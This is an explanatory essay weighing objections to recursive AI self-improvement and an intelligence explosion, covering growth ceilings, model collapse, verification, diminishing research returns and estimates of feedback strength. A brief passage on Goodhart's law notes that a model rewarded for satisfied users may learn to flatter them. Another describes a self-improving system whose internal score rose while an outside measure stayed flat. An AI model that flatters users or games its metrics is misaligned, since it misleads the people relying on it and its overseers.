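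A common objection to predictions of an intelligence explosion is that growth always levels off, so a curve that looks exponential turns out to be S-shaped. People who predict an explosion can accept this. Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes AI capability will become infinite. The disagreement is about how capable AI would become before the curve flattened.

If some physical limit stopped the r = 1.5 curve at 40,000, the model would be wrong only about the last four days of a two-year period. It would correctly predict everything up to that point, including the 40,000-fold increase.

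The early part of a curve also reveals very little about its ceiling. In the standard equation for S-shaped growth, the growth rate falls in proportion to A's share of the ceiling. When A has risen from 1 to 10, growth is 1% slower than exponential if the ceiling is 1,000 and 0.001% slower if the ceiling is a million, so both curves still look like an exponential with no ceiling.

Ord lists several possible ceilings on improvement. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Lower ceilings might come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data, and improvement could stall earlier still because of a flaw in the system that started the loop. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had brought human intelligence close to the maximum. This is a good reason to think that minds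 far beyond ours are possible, but not to think that the first self-improving systems could reach that level.

Thorstad's example of world population shows that a plateau can also be lower than earlier growth suggests. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and its growth seemed to have no limit, but the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion. If AI followed a similar curve and levelled off at less than three times its present capability, it would be far from superintelligence on most scales. Defenders of the intelligence explosion therefore need evidence that growth will continue over a very wide range, and Thorstad is right that a period of rapid growth isn't enough.

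In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that RSI probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing "probably". He doesn't conclude that RSI is safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, progress wouldn't accelerate after the initial jump, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate.

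## Objection: a machine cannot raise its intelligence by working on itself alone

In the growth equation, an AI system's capability is a single number that feeds back into its own growth. Some critics deny that intelligence is a quantity. Others think a better brain gains little without a body, a culture and fresh experience, or that a system cut off from the outside world can't determine whether a change is an improvement or a mistake.

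### Whether intelligence comes in amounts

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2017 that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to say that a machine will be smarter than people. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which no person can do, but that doesn't make squirrels smarter than people overall. On his blog, The Technium, Kelly lists five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, including that intelligence can expand without limit, and finds no evidence for any of them.

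The psychologist Steven Pinker takes a similar view. He argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that however clever it is, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment (quoted in Alexander, 2026, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*). Pinker made this argument in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), after the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him in September 2026 to a public debate about AI, which he declined. In an earlier exchange, Pinker had asked why anyone would care whether the best automated driver was also a good babysitter. He returned to the dispute in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). The writer Hollis Robbins, in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), credits him for calling intelligence a mechanism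 and not an elixir.

Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people in the same sense. He also cites evidence for a general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Among AI models, those that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.

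The evidence from AI models is weaker than it looks. Each generation has had more compute, more data and more training on almost every kind of task, so its abilities would improve together even if they were unrelated, as a child's height and vocabulary do. Comparing models of the same age and size would be a better test. Alexander's argument about Pinker's record is stronger. In 2022, language models couldn't reliably answer how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such failures, but GPT-4 answered the question easily.

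Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected about 70 expert definitions of intelligence and found no two that quite matched. But people measured temperature usefully long before physicists understood heat. This worked because different thermometers gave broadly similar readings, whereas the results of different AI tests are less consistent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't replace his video editor.

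An intelligence explosion doesn't require a general scale of intelligence, as Chalmers's version of the argument shows. A system that designs excellent successors keeps the loop of improvement going even if it would be bad at unrelated tasks, such as looking after children.

In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh made a version of the objection that is harder to answer. He distinguished the ability to do a task from the ability to get better at it. A brilliant chess player may not know how to train another one, and an AI system might write superb software without knowing how to build a better AI system. This is a good reason not to infer an intelligence explosion from high scores on general tests. It doesn't apply to a system that has already shown it can do AI research, since the ability to do AI research is the ability to make AI better.

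### An explosion in only a few skills

Cunningham and colleagues work out what would follow if AI improved quickly at AI research and slowly at other things. In their model, only the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms feed the loop. Growth in the broad, economically valuable ones depends on how much of the improvement reaches them:

growth of broad capability = growth of algorithmic efficiency × pass-through

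Pass-through is the percentage rise in broad capability for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the growth rate of efficiency rises by 10% each time efficiency doubles. If pass-through falls by 30% over one such doubling, broad capability grows 23% more slowly than before (1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77), so the laboratory's customers would see progress slow down even as efficiency exploded.

Pass-through could fall because different kinds of work need different data. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so larger training runs might be enough to produce superhuman algorithm designers. But learning to run a school or settle a family dispute may require examples that nobody has collected.

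Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow explosion would plausibly also cover coding and much of mathematics, where success is easy to check. AI might then prove theorems and write software far better than any team of people, yet remain a mediocre manager. Such an AI would fall short of superintelligence, but it could still do harm, because it might also become very good at breaking into computers, where success is easy to check too.

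Patel doubts that progress would stay narrow for long. Researchers developed the transformer to improve machine translation, but this neural network design now underlies today's language models and is also good at generating images. Developers first tuned reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other things. Patel expects a burst of progress in AI research to bring general gains in the same way.

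These examples show that a good learning method can spread to new subjects, but the method still needed suitable data in each one. An image generator, for example, has to learn from images. A narrow explosion would probably spread quickly to subjects where data is plentiful or easy to make, and much more slowly to the rest.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet argued that people who expect an explosion imagine intelligence as a brain in a jar, which can grow regardless of its surroundings. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was testing whether Chollet had ruled out an explosion, not trying to prove that one will happen.

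**No intelligence is general.** Chollet starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. He infers that intelligence is always specialized for a particular kind of problem, such as those involved in living as an octopus or as a human.

Yudkowsky answers that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, whereas the real world is full of them. He illustrates this with coins. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one particular coin and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from experience instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives

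chance of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at one half before any flips, and at five sixths after four heads and no tails. After a couple of hundred flips, it does almost as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, because a person would notice a sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails, while Laplace's rule would go on giving each side about half. So generality comes in degrees, and humans, who have walked on the Moon, have more of it than octopuses. The theorem therefore does not prove impossibility, though how much more general than a human a mind could be remains an open question.

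**A mind needs a body and an upbringing.** Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and points out that children who grow up in the wild never properly learn language. He concludes that improving the brain alone achieves little, because mind, senses and environment have to develop together.

Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience, but not that it needs decades of it. Human children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection for brains that could develop without them. Engineers can also build things that never evolved, such as cars. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far better than any person.

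Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules are fixed, a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, and every game has a clear winner. AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can overtake a human tradition on its own when it has a perfect test of success, which most traditions, such as medicine and law, lack.

Chollet argues that if the brain alone determined what people could achieve, those with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over their circumstances, and they mostly don't. Yudkowsky replies that people differ very little from one another compared with how much minds could differ. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. Judging the limits of intelligence by the cleverest humans would be like concluding that no primate could build a rocket because the cleverest chimpanzee never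 has.

**It takes a civilisation to build an AI.** No individual could create a superhuman AI without the accumulated work of countless people, and Chollet infers that no single AI could build a better one either. Yudkowsky replies that a larger group doesn't always do better, and cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had worked out their moves together online. Human brains cooperate badly because they can exchange information only through slow speech and writing, and linked computers wouldn't have that problem. Yudkowsky admits that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, they would still have to wait for experiments, so he would expect progress to speed up perhaps fiftyfold.

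**Self-improving systems already exist, but they improve slowly.** Robots help to make better robots, and science produces instruments for doing more science. Chollet argues that such systems improve linearly because other parts of the system hold them back. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially. This supports his claim that feedback can produce exponential growth, but the economy is a poor model of a machine working alone, because population and investment grew along with it. He also agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, and blames human bureaucracy, but he offers little evidence for this explanation, which favors his side of the argument.

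In a 2021 essay, Ted Chiang makes a related argument using a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler that produces fast programs can translate its own code and so become faster. Doing this a second time changes nothing, because the faster compiler produces the same programs as the slow one. Chiang thinks individuals can't make themselves more and more intelligent, but civilisations can, by inventing tools such as writing and better numerals. The compiler example shows that applying a program to itself isn't enough for continual improvement. It is less relevant to an AI that does research, which, unlike a compiler, could invent new ways to make programs faster.

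Chollet and Yudkowsky were each partly right about the nine years that followed. AI became general by learning from what civilisation had written down, as Chollet's account would suggest, and no system became general by working on itself alone. But AI didn't need a body or a childhood. Yudkowsky asked in 2017, "It can't eat the Internet?", and language models have since done more or less that. Culture is essential to machine intelligence, but a machine can take in a great deal of it in a few months. An automated researcher would also have its laboratory's code, papers and computers to work with, so it would not be working in isolation.

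### When models learn from their own output

The internet contains a limited amount of human writing, and a system that keeps improving will need more to learn from. It could write its own training data, but it risks model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the output of the one before and quality declines.

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 articles, one of which mentions a rare disease. The model then writes 1,000 new articles in the same proportions. On average one of them will mention the disease, but there is a 37% chance that none will. In that case a second model that learns only from these articles will never encounter the disease, and neither will its successors. After three generations the chance that the disease has vanished is about 63%. Rare facts and unusual styles tend to disappear first, so the text becomes more uniform.

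In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this decay in language models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) also reports Hector Zenil's theoretical argument that decay is unavoidable if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero.

Later research made the result much less alarming. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models didn't collapse when each generation learned from the original human data as well as all the artificial data made so far. In the example above, the article about the rare disease would stay in the training data in every round. Laboratories have no reason to throw their human data away, so they can avoid the pure form of collapse. Chen and colleagues conclude that closed loops degrade but that no practical system has to be closed. Researchers still don't know how little outside information would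 be enough to prevent the degradation.

Keeping the old articles prevents decay, but it adds nothing to what people already knew about the disease. Data could therefore still limit progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, researchers disagree about how much, because many better algorithms work by extracting more from the same data.

### Why checkable work improves fastest

Models became so good at mathematics and programming partly by training on their own work, even though model collapse seems to imply that this can't make a model more capable. The difference is that in reinforcement learning, something other than the model checks its proofs and programs, which adds information the model lacked about which attempts were right.

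Checks vary greatly in reliability. Chen and colleagues rank them by reliability and observe that researchers have demonstrated more self-improvement where the checks are more reliable. They describe this as a pattern in the papers they read, not a measured law.

| Kind of check | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker accepts or rejects each step | Few tasks can take this form |
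| Running the result | A program passes or fails its tests | A program can pass and still be wrong |
| Another model's judgment | A second model grades an essay | The grade is only as good as the grader |
| The model's own judgment | The model prefers the answer it is surest of | It rewards confident mistakes |

Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount they changed each round fell by 55%, and they mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get them making substantive changes again.

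A reliable check doesn't guarantee steady improvement. In another study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model learned to program from pass-or-fail tests of its code. Its success rate rose and then collapsed within the same training run, sometimes almost to zero.

### What 1,250 papers on self-improvement are about

Chen and colleagues' July 2026 survey covers 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Its central distinction is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external standard, such as a set of tests. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard, so there is no fixed measure of whether it is getting better or merely different.

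Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind of self-improvement. The system usually produces its own signal of success, and a person reviews the results. Few describe a loop without human review, and even fewer describe a system that rewrites its own definition of "better".

One of the most autonomous systems in the survey spent several weeks refining a model with 30 billion parameters. It chose the data, launched the training runs and decided what to keep without human involvement. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, its internal score kept rising while its score on an outside measure stayed flat, and the system began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. It could detect the problem only because it had the outside measure. People had also set the goal and the range of options it searched.

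The survey is a better guide to published research than to what is possible. Three quarters of the papers date from 2026, so most are too recent for their value to be clear. Only one person corrected the classification. Papers are also concentrated in areas where experiments need few resources and results are easy to check. The most advanced work takes place inside companies that publish only part of it.

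Bounded self-refinement, in which AI improves itself by fixed standards while people choose the direction, might be enough for very fast progress. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that none of the theoretical limits they review applies to it. A laboratory could work this way for years, with AI doing almost everything except deciding what counts as success.

### Whether AI research has reliable yardsticks

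If AI improves fastest at work that a computer can check, how quickly it improves at AI research depends largely on whether a computer can check that research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, Patel argued that it can. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He replied to his critics on 24 November.

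Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had passed over the hardest part, which is turning vague aims into measures that are hard to cheat. She considers this most of the work of building AGI. Somebody has to decide what to score before a system can improve a score, and most of what people want from AI is vague. Any simple measure also tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a model that earns points for satisfied users may learn to flatter them.

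Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which he regards as the basis of progress in pretraining. They can count the open mathematics problems a model solves, or measure how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also give a model only what people had written by 1700 and see how long it takes to work out general relativity.

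Prediction of unseen text is the best of these tests, because it takes little compute and is hard to cheat as long as the test text stays out of the training data. But it is also the furthest from what people want, since a model that predicts text slightly better might be a better assistant or only a better mimic of internet prose. The video game test is closer to general intelligence, but a game is no longer unfamiliar after a system has played it, so testers would need a constant supply of new ones. Patel has shown that parts of AI research have good measures of progress, but Wu is still right about the parts that begin with a vague aim, such as choosing which questions are worth studying.

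They also disagree about where the data will come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text. Patel infers that AI could do this work as soon as it is good at machine learning, without being an expert in every subject the data covers.

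Reinforcement learning is less self-sufficient. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry worth about $10 billion that sells practice tasks to the laboratories. To teach a model about cross-border company takeovers, for example, a data company hires someone who has worked on them to design realistic documents, a task and the criteria for success. AI agents are starting to help, even with interviewing the expert, but the knowledge of what a good takeover looks like still comes from a person. A loop that relied on such tasks would therefore still need human expertise. This account is broadly compatible with Patel's study, because the two concern different phases of training.

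### Where the "self" ends

Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. The AI agents in a group that can resemble a research team are usually copies of one model, with the same training and much the same blind spots. He compares this closed loop to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until only noise is left. He argues that the system needs a source of variety to keep improving.

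Salvaggio supports this with a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the agents' work. The agents could do the engineering but kept following approaches that had plainly failed. This is better evidence about their judgment than about closed loops, since they were running real experiments and could have learned from the results.

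His question is still useful, because the strength of the objection depends on the answer. If the self is one model with no new information, the objection is correct, because the model would soon be rewording its own ideas. Chiang's compiler and the brain in a jar that Chollet attacked are both in that position. But nobody is trying to build an intelligence explosion that way. The self that companies hope to improve is more like a whole laboratory, with test suites, purchased data, experiments and millions of customers who complain when something goes wrong. A laboratory isn't working on itself alone, and it can keep improving for as long as those sources provide new information.

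## Objection: improvements get harder to find

A laboratory with fresh data and reliable tests can keep improving its models, but each improvement may take more work than the last. Economists call this diminishing returns. If returns diminish sharply enough, they refute the fourth premise of the explosion argument, that each round of self-improvement yields enough to keep the next one from slowing.

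### The complexity brake and recalcitrance

In 2011, Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that technological progress faces a "complexity brake", because the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected technology to advance faster and faster because each advance supplies tools for the next. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* applies the complexity brake to current AI. It predicts that models will become central to AI development but that friction will prevent runaway self-improvement, since adding more agents and compute to a problem also adds loss and repetition.

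The 2011 version is weaker now because it was about understanding intelligence, a step that the developers of language models mostly skipped. They trained large networks on text and got capable systems whose workings nobody fully understands. But engineering can get harder too, so the brake could still apply to the search for better training methods.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same issue into an equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

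rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system works on improving itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks what happens if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence. A system ten times as intelligent would put in about ten times the effort, but on problems about ten times as hard. It would therefore gain roughly the same amount of intelligence each year, which is linear growth rather than an explosion. Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities, so his equation shows what people disagree about but can't settle it.

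### Whether prediction has a ceiling

Benthall tries to make the question more precise by looking at a single ability, prediction, which an intelligent system needs for almost everything else. He imagines a system that starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis, called its prior, and revises those beliefs as data arrive. It could improve in four ways:

- **Accuracy.** It could calculate the revisions more exactly, but not better than perfectly.
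- **Speed.** It could calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- **Prior.** It could start from better beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them, because a prior is whatever it believed before it saw any evidence.
- **Data.** It could learn from more informative data, with no known limit, but it would have to get the data from outside.

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve much by rewriting itself, and that people worried about superintelligence should think more about who has access to data. He doesn't consider the argument decisive.

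The usual reply is that a distant ceiling doesn't slow growth near the human level. Today's models are nowhere near perfect prediction. The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, and all of that progress happened below Benthall's ceilings. His point about priors is also weaker than it looks, because a laboratory can test several designs and base its next model on the one that learns best. Although neither model chose its own built-in assumptions, the new one starts with better ones than the old.

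This reply answers an argument from limits, but improvements could become very hard to find long before a system nears any limit. The evidence for this comes from the history of research in other fields.

### Thorstad's argument

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research productivity, or how much progress a given amount of research produces. One of their main examples was Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18, so the industry needed about 18 times as much research to maintain that pace.

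Thorstad uses this result in an argument that runs as follows:

1. An intelligence explosion requires growth to stay extremely fast while machine intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18.
2. Such a claim is implausible enough to need very strong evidence. Showing that it is physically possible isn't enough.
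3. In most fields, research becomes less productive as it advances.
4. AI is unlikely to be an exception, since the chips it runs on are not.
5. Until somebody supplies the strong evidence, people should consider an explosion improbable.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, while those left at the end are deep down and wary. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

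Not everyone will accept the second step, because people disagree about what kind of growth is normal. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population and economic growth had both sped up over the past million years. Long-term acceleration therefore has a precedent, though it took far longer than anything in Bostrom's model.

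The fourth step has a more serious problem. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, a roughly three-millionfold increase. Research effort had to double only about four times. If better chips had added research effort in proportion to their power, the industry would have had far more than it needed. They didn't, because people designed the chips, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double the number of engineers.

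Software that does AI research could be different, because making it more efficient produces more researchers. So Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find, but an explosion could still happen if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

### Better researchers against harder problems

The usual measure of this race is r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of total research effort. This r is different from the exponent r in the growth equation, though for both, 1 is the dividing line between slowing down and speeding up. For Moore's law, about four doublings of research effort produced 21 doublings, so r is roughly 5.

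Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so the number of AI researchers doubles each time the software becomes twice as efficient. Suppose also that the researchers don't duplicate one another's work, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

If r is 0.5, keeping up the pace after each doubling takes four times the effort, but the AI supplies only twice as much, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If r is 2, keeping up the pace takes only 41% more effort. The AI still supplies twice as much, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last.

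| Doublings of efficiency | Time taken if r = 0.5 | Time taken if r = 1 | Time taken if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 12 months |
| 2 | 3 years | 2 years | 20 months |
| 3 | 7 years | 3 years | 26 months |
| 5 | 31 years | 5 years | 34 months |
| 10 | 1,023 years | 10 years | 40 months |

With an r of 2, the doubling times never add up to more than about 41 months, however many doublings there are, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite near month 41. Real progress would hit some limit first, but ten doublings would already make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

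The model's omissions could make its estimates too low or too high. It counts additional researchers but not more intelligent ones. AI could also work on making its successors smarter, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such models as something of a lower bound. However, a million copies of one model may well repeat each other's work, according to Interconnects. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* runs a similar simulation and holds the compute for experiments constant, which matters a great deal if researchers need to test their ideas.

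### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used several statistical methods to estimate it in *Estimating idea production* (2024). Their estimates vary by type of software, with the chess program Stockfish below 1 and image recognition above 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson thought r for AI research was more likely than not to be above 1, but could easily be below.

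These estimates are consistent with the evidence that ideas get harder to find. As Cunningham and colleagues note, both studies suggest that software progress would not accelerate without some further feedback, such as AI joining the research. The disagreement with sceptics is about whether that feedback would be strong enough to accelerate progress.

For language models the uncertainty is easy to see, because the published figures for efficiency vary so much. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort at the leading laboratories roughly triples each year, based on growth in staff and in chips. The value of r then depends on which estimate of efficiency one believes:

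| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, at the largest scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, from an earlier study | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, from a later study | 10-fold | 2.1 |

These figures don't show whether the loop would fizzle out or explode. The difference between the rows for small and large training runs also points to a possible bias. Many new methods help a large training run much more than a small one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. Many past discoveries therefore became more valuable as compute grew.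 In an explosion driven by software alone, compute would stay roughly fixed and that bonus would disappear, so past data may overstate r.

Davidson thinks the correction is small. He imagines a company that trains its 2026 model with three times as much compute as its 2025 model. If the old methods would have needed ten times the 2025 compute to match the new model, the company would conclude that efficiency had risen 3.3-fold (10 ÷ 3). But it should test the new methods with only the 2025 amount of compute. The old methods would need 2.5 times as much compute to match that result, so the true gain is 2.5-fold.

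The correction is small, but it could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. If research effort tripled that year, the first figure would put r at 1.1 and the second at 0.83. If the first doubling took 12 months, ten doublings would take less than eight years in the first case and about 20 in the second. Davidson made up the numbers, so they aren't evidence of the true value of r, but the example shows that a small correction can move an estimate close to 1 from one side of it to the other.

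Growing compute may have caused some of the bias. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for other methods, and might find some that they could have found earlier.

Newer evidence leans towards diminishing returns. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied the data in November 2026 and found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the one before. They also fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but, as with Moore's law, doesn't rule one out.

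### How much a better model helps research

So far AI has done only part of the research, so r isn't enough to judge the loop as it exists today. It is also necessary to know how much a better model speeds up the people and machines working on the next one. Cunningham and colleagues combine the two in a condition for self-sustaining acceleration, measuring capability with Epoch AI's index, the ECI:

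return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points from greater efficiency > 1

The **return to research** is what the previous pages called r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year.

**The gain in research effort per ECI point** is the proportional increase in the research a laboratory gets done when its best model scores one point higher. There is almost no direct evidence for this number, so instead of assuming a value, they work out how large it would have to be.

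Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute gives an estimate of how many ECI points greater efficiency adds, assuming that doubling efficiency is worth as much as doubling compute. The conversion factor is about 6.5, or roughly 4.5 ECI points per doubling. It seems to have stayed about the same over a very wide range of compute.

Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, the acceleration sustains itself if one ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

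To see why, imagine that efficiency doubles. The next model gains 4.5 points, and each point raises research effort by a little over 15%, so research effort doubles too. With a return of 1, that doubles efficiency again, and the process repeats.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate of the real figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would lead to a further gain of about 47%, then one of about 24%, and the gains would continue to shrink toward zero. AI would still get better as laboratories bought chips and hired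 people, but it wouldn't accelerate on its own.

The 9% is very likely too high as an average. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and research also needs compute, so doing their tasks faster doesn't speed up all of it. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, gains of that size would mean only 2% to 4% per point.

But an average can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, and observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the engineers were right about the fourfold gain but all of it came from the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 as a whole than about whether the loop is sustaining itself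 now.

### Why Naam's figure is so much larger

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues, but by their figures the loop would need to be less than twice as strong, since 15% is 1.7 times 9%.

The most likely explanation is that there are two ways to estimate how much a better model helps research, and they give very different answers. The 9% comes from asking engineers how productive they are. The other method, which Cunningham and colleagues also describe, starts from what laboratories spend:

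gain in research effort per ECI point = value of a point × share of research spending that goes on running AI

The value of an ECI point is measured in extra AI labour. In older data, this value is between 0.15 and 0.3, meaning that a model one point better is about as useful as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. The spending share matters because a company that spends sensibly will spend more on the inputs that contribute more. If it spends very little on AI agents, they probably aren't contributing much.

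No laboratory publishes that share. If it were 10%, one ECI point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%, and the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach the threshold, which is exactly Naam's range. Naam may have calculated it differently, but the same model can support both his figure and the much smaller gap, depending on the share.

Neither method is clearly better. Self-reports are exaggerated, but they are recent. The spending method doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity, but its value for a point combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and the estimates behind it date from 2023. The share could also be changing very fast. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the part of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. To reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory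 would have to spend half its research budget on running AI if a point were worth 0.3, and the whole budget if a point were worth only 0.15.

Smith summarises Naam's other reasons for doubt. OpenAI's data suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and each further gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration, but he wrote in September, before METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

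He still expects AI to improve very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. He also notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that he could be making the same mistake.

### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other, and dies out if each infects fewer. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to improvements in AI. Each improvement makes research more productive, but it also leaves harder problems behind. His reproduction number compares the two effects:

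reproduction number = (potential gain × share that gets through) / rise in difficulty

The potential gain is how much a better model would raise research productivity if there were no bottlenecks. The share that gets through is the part of that gain that contributes to the next model. Some is lost, for example, when people don't have time to review the code that AI writes. If the potential gain is 3, half of it gets through and the rise in difficulty is 2, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the effects of an improvement fade. If faster reviewing raised the share to 70%, the number would be 1.05 and the effects would grow, even though the model was no more capable.

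The speed of progress, then, is a poor guide to whether the loop sustains itself. A company that doubles its spending may advance much faster, but in Burtsev's basic model the reproduction number stays the same. That number can also pass 1 without anybody noticing. If it is 1.2 and a new model takes six months to develop, the effect of a single improvement takes almost two years to double, however much the company spends. A smooth line on a chart of AI capability is therefore weak evidence that the reproduction number is still below 1.

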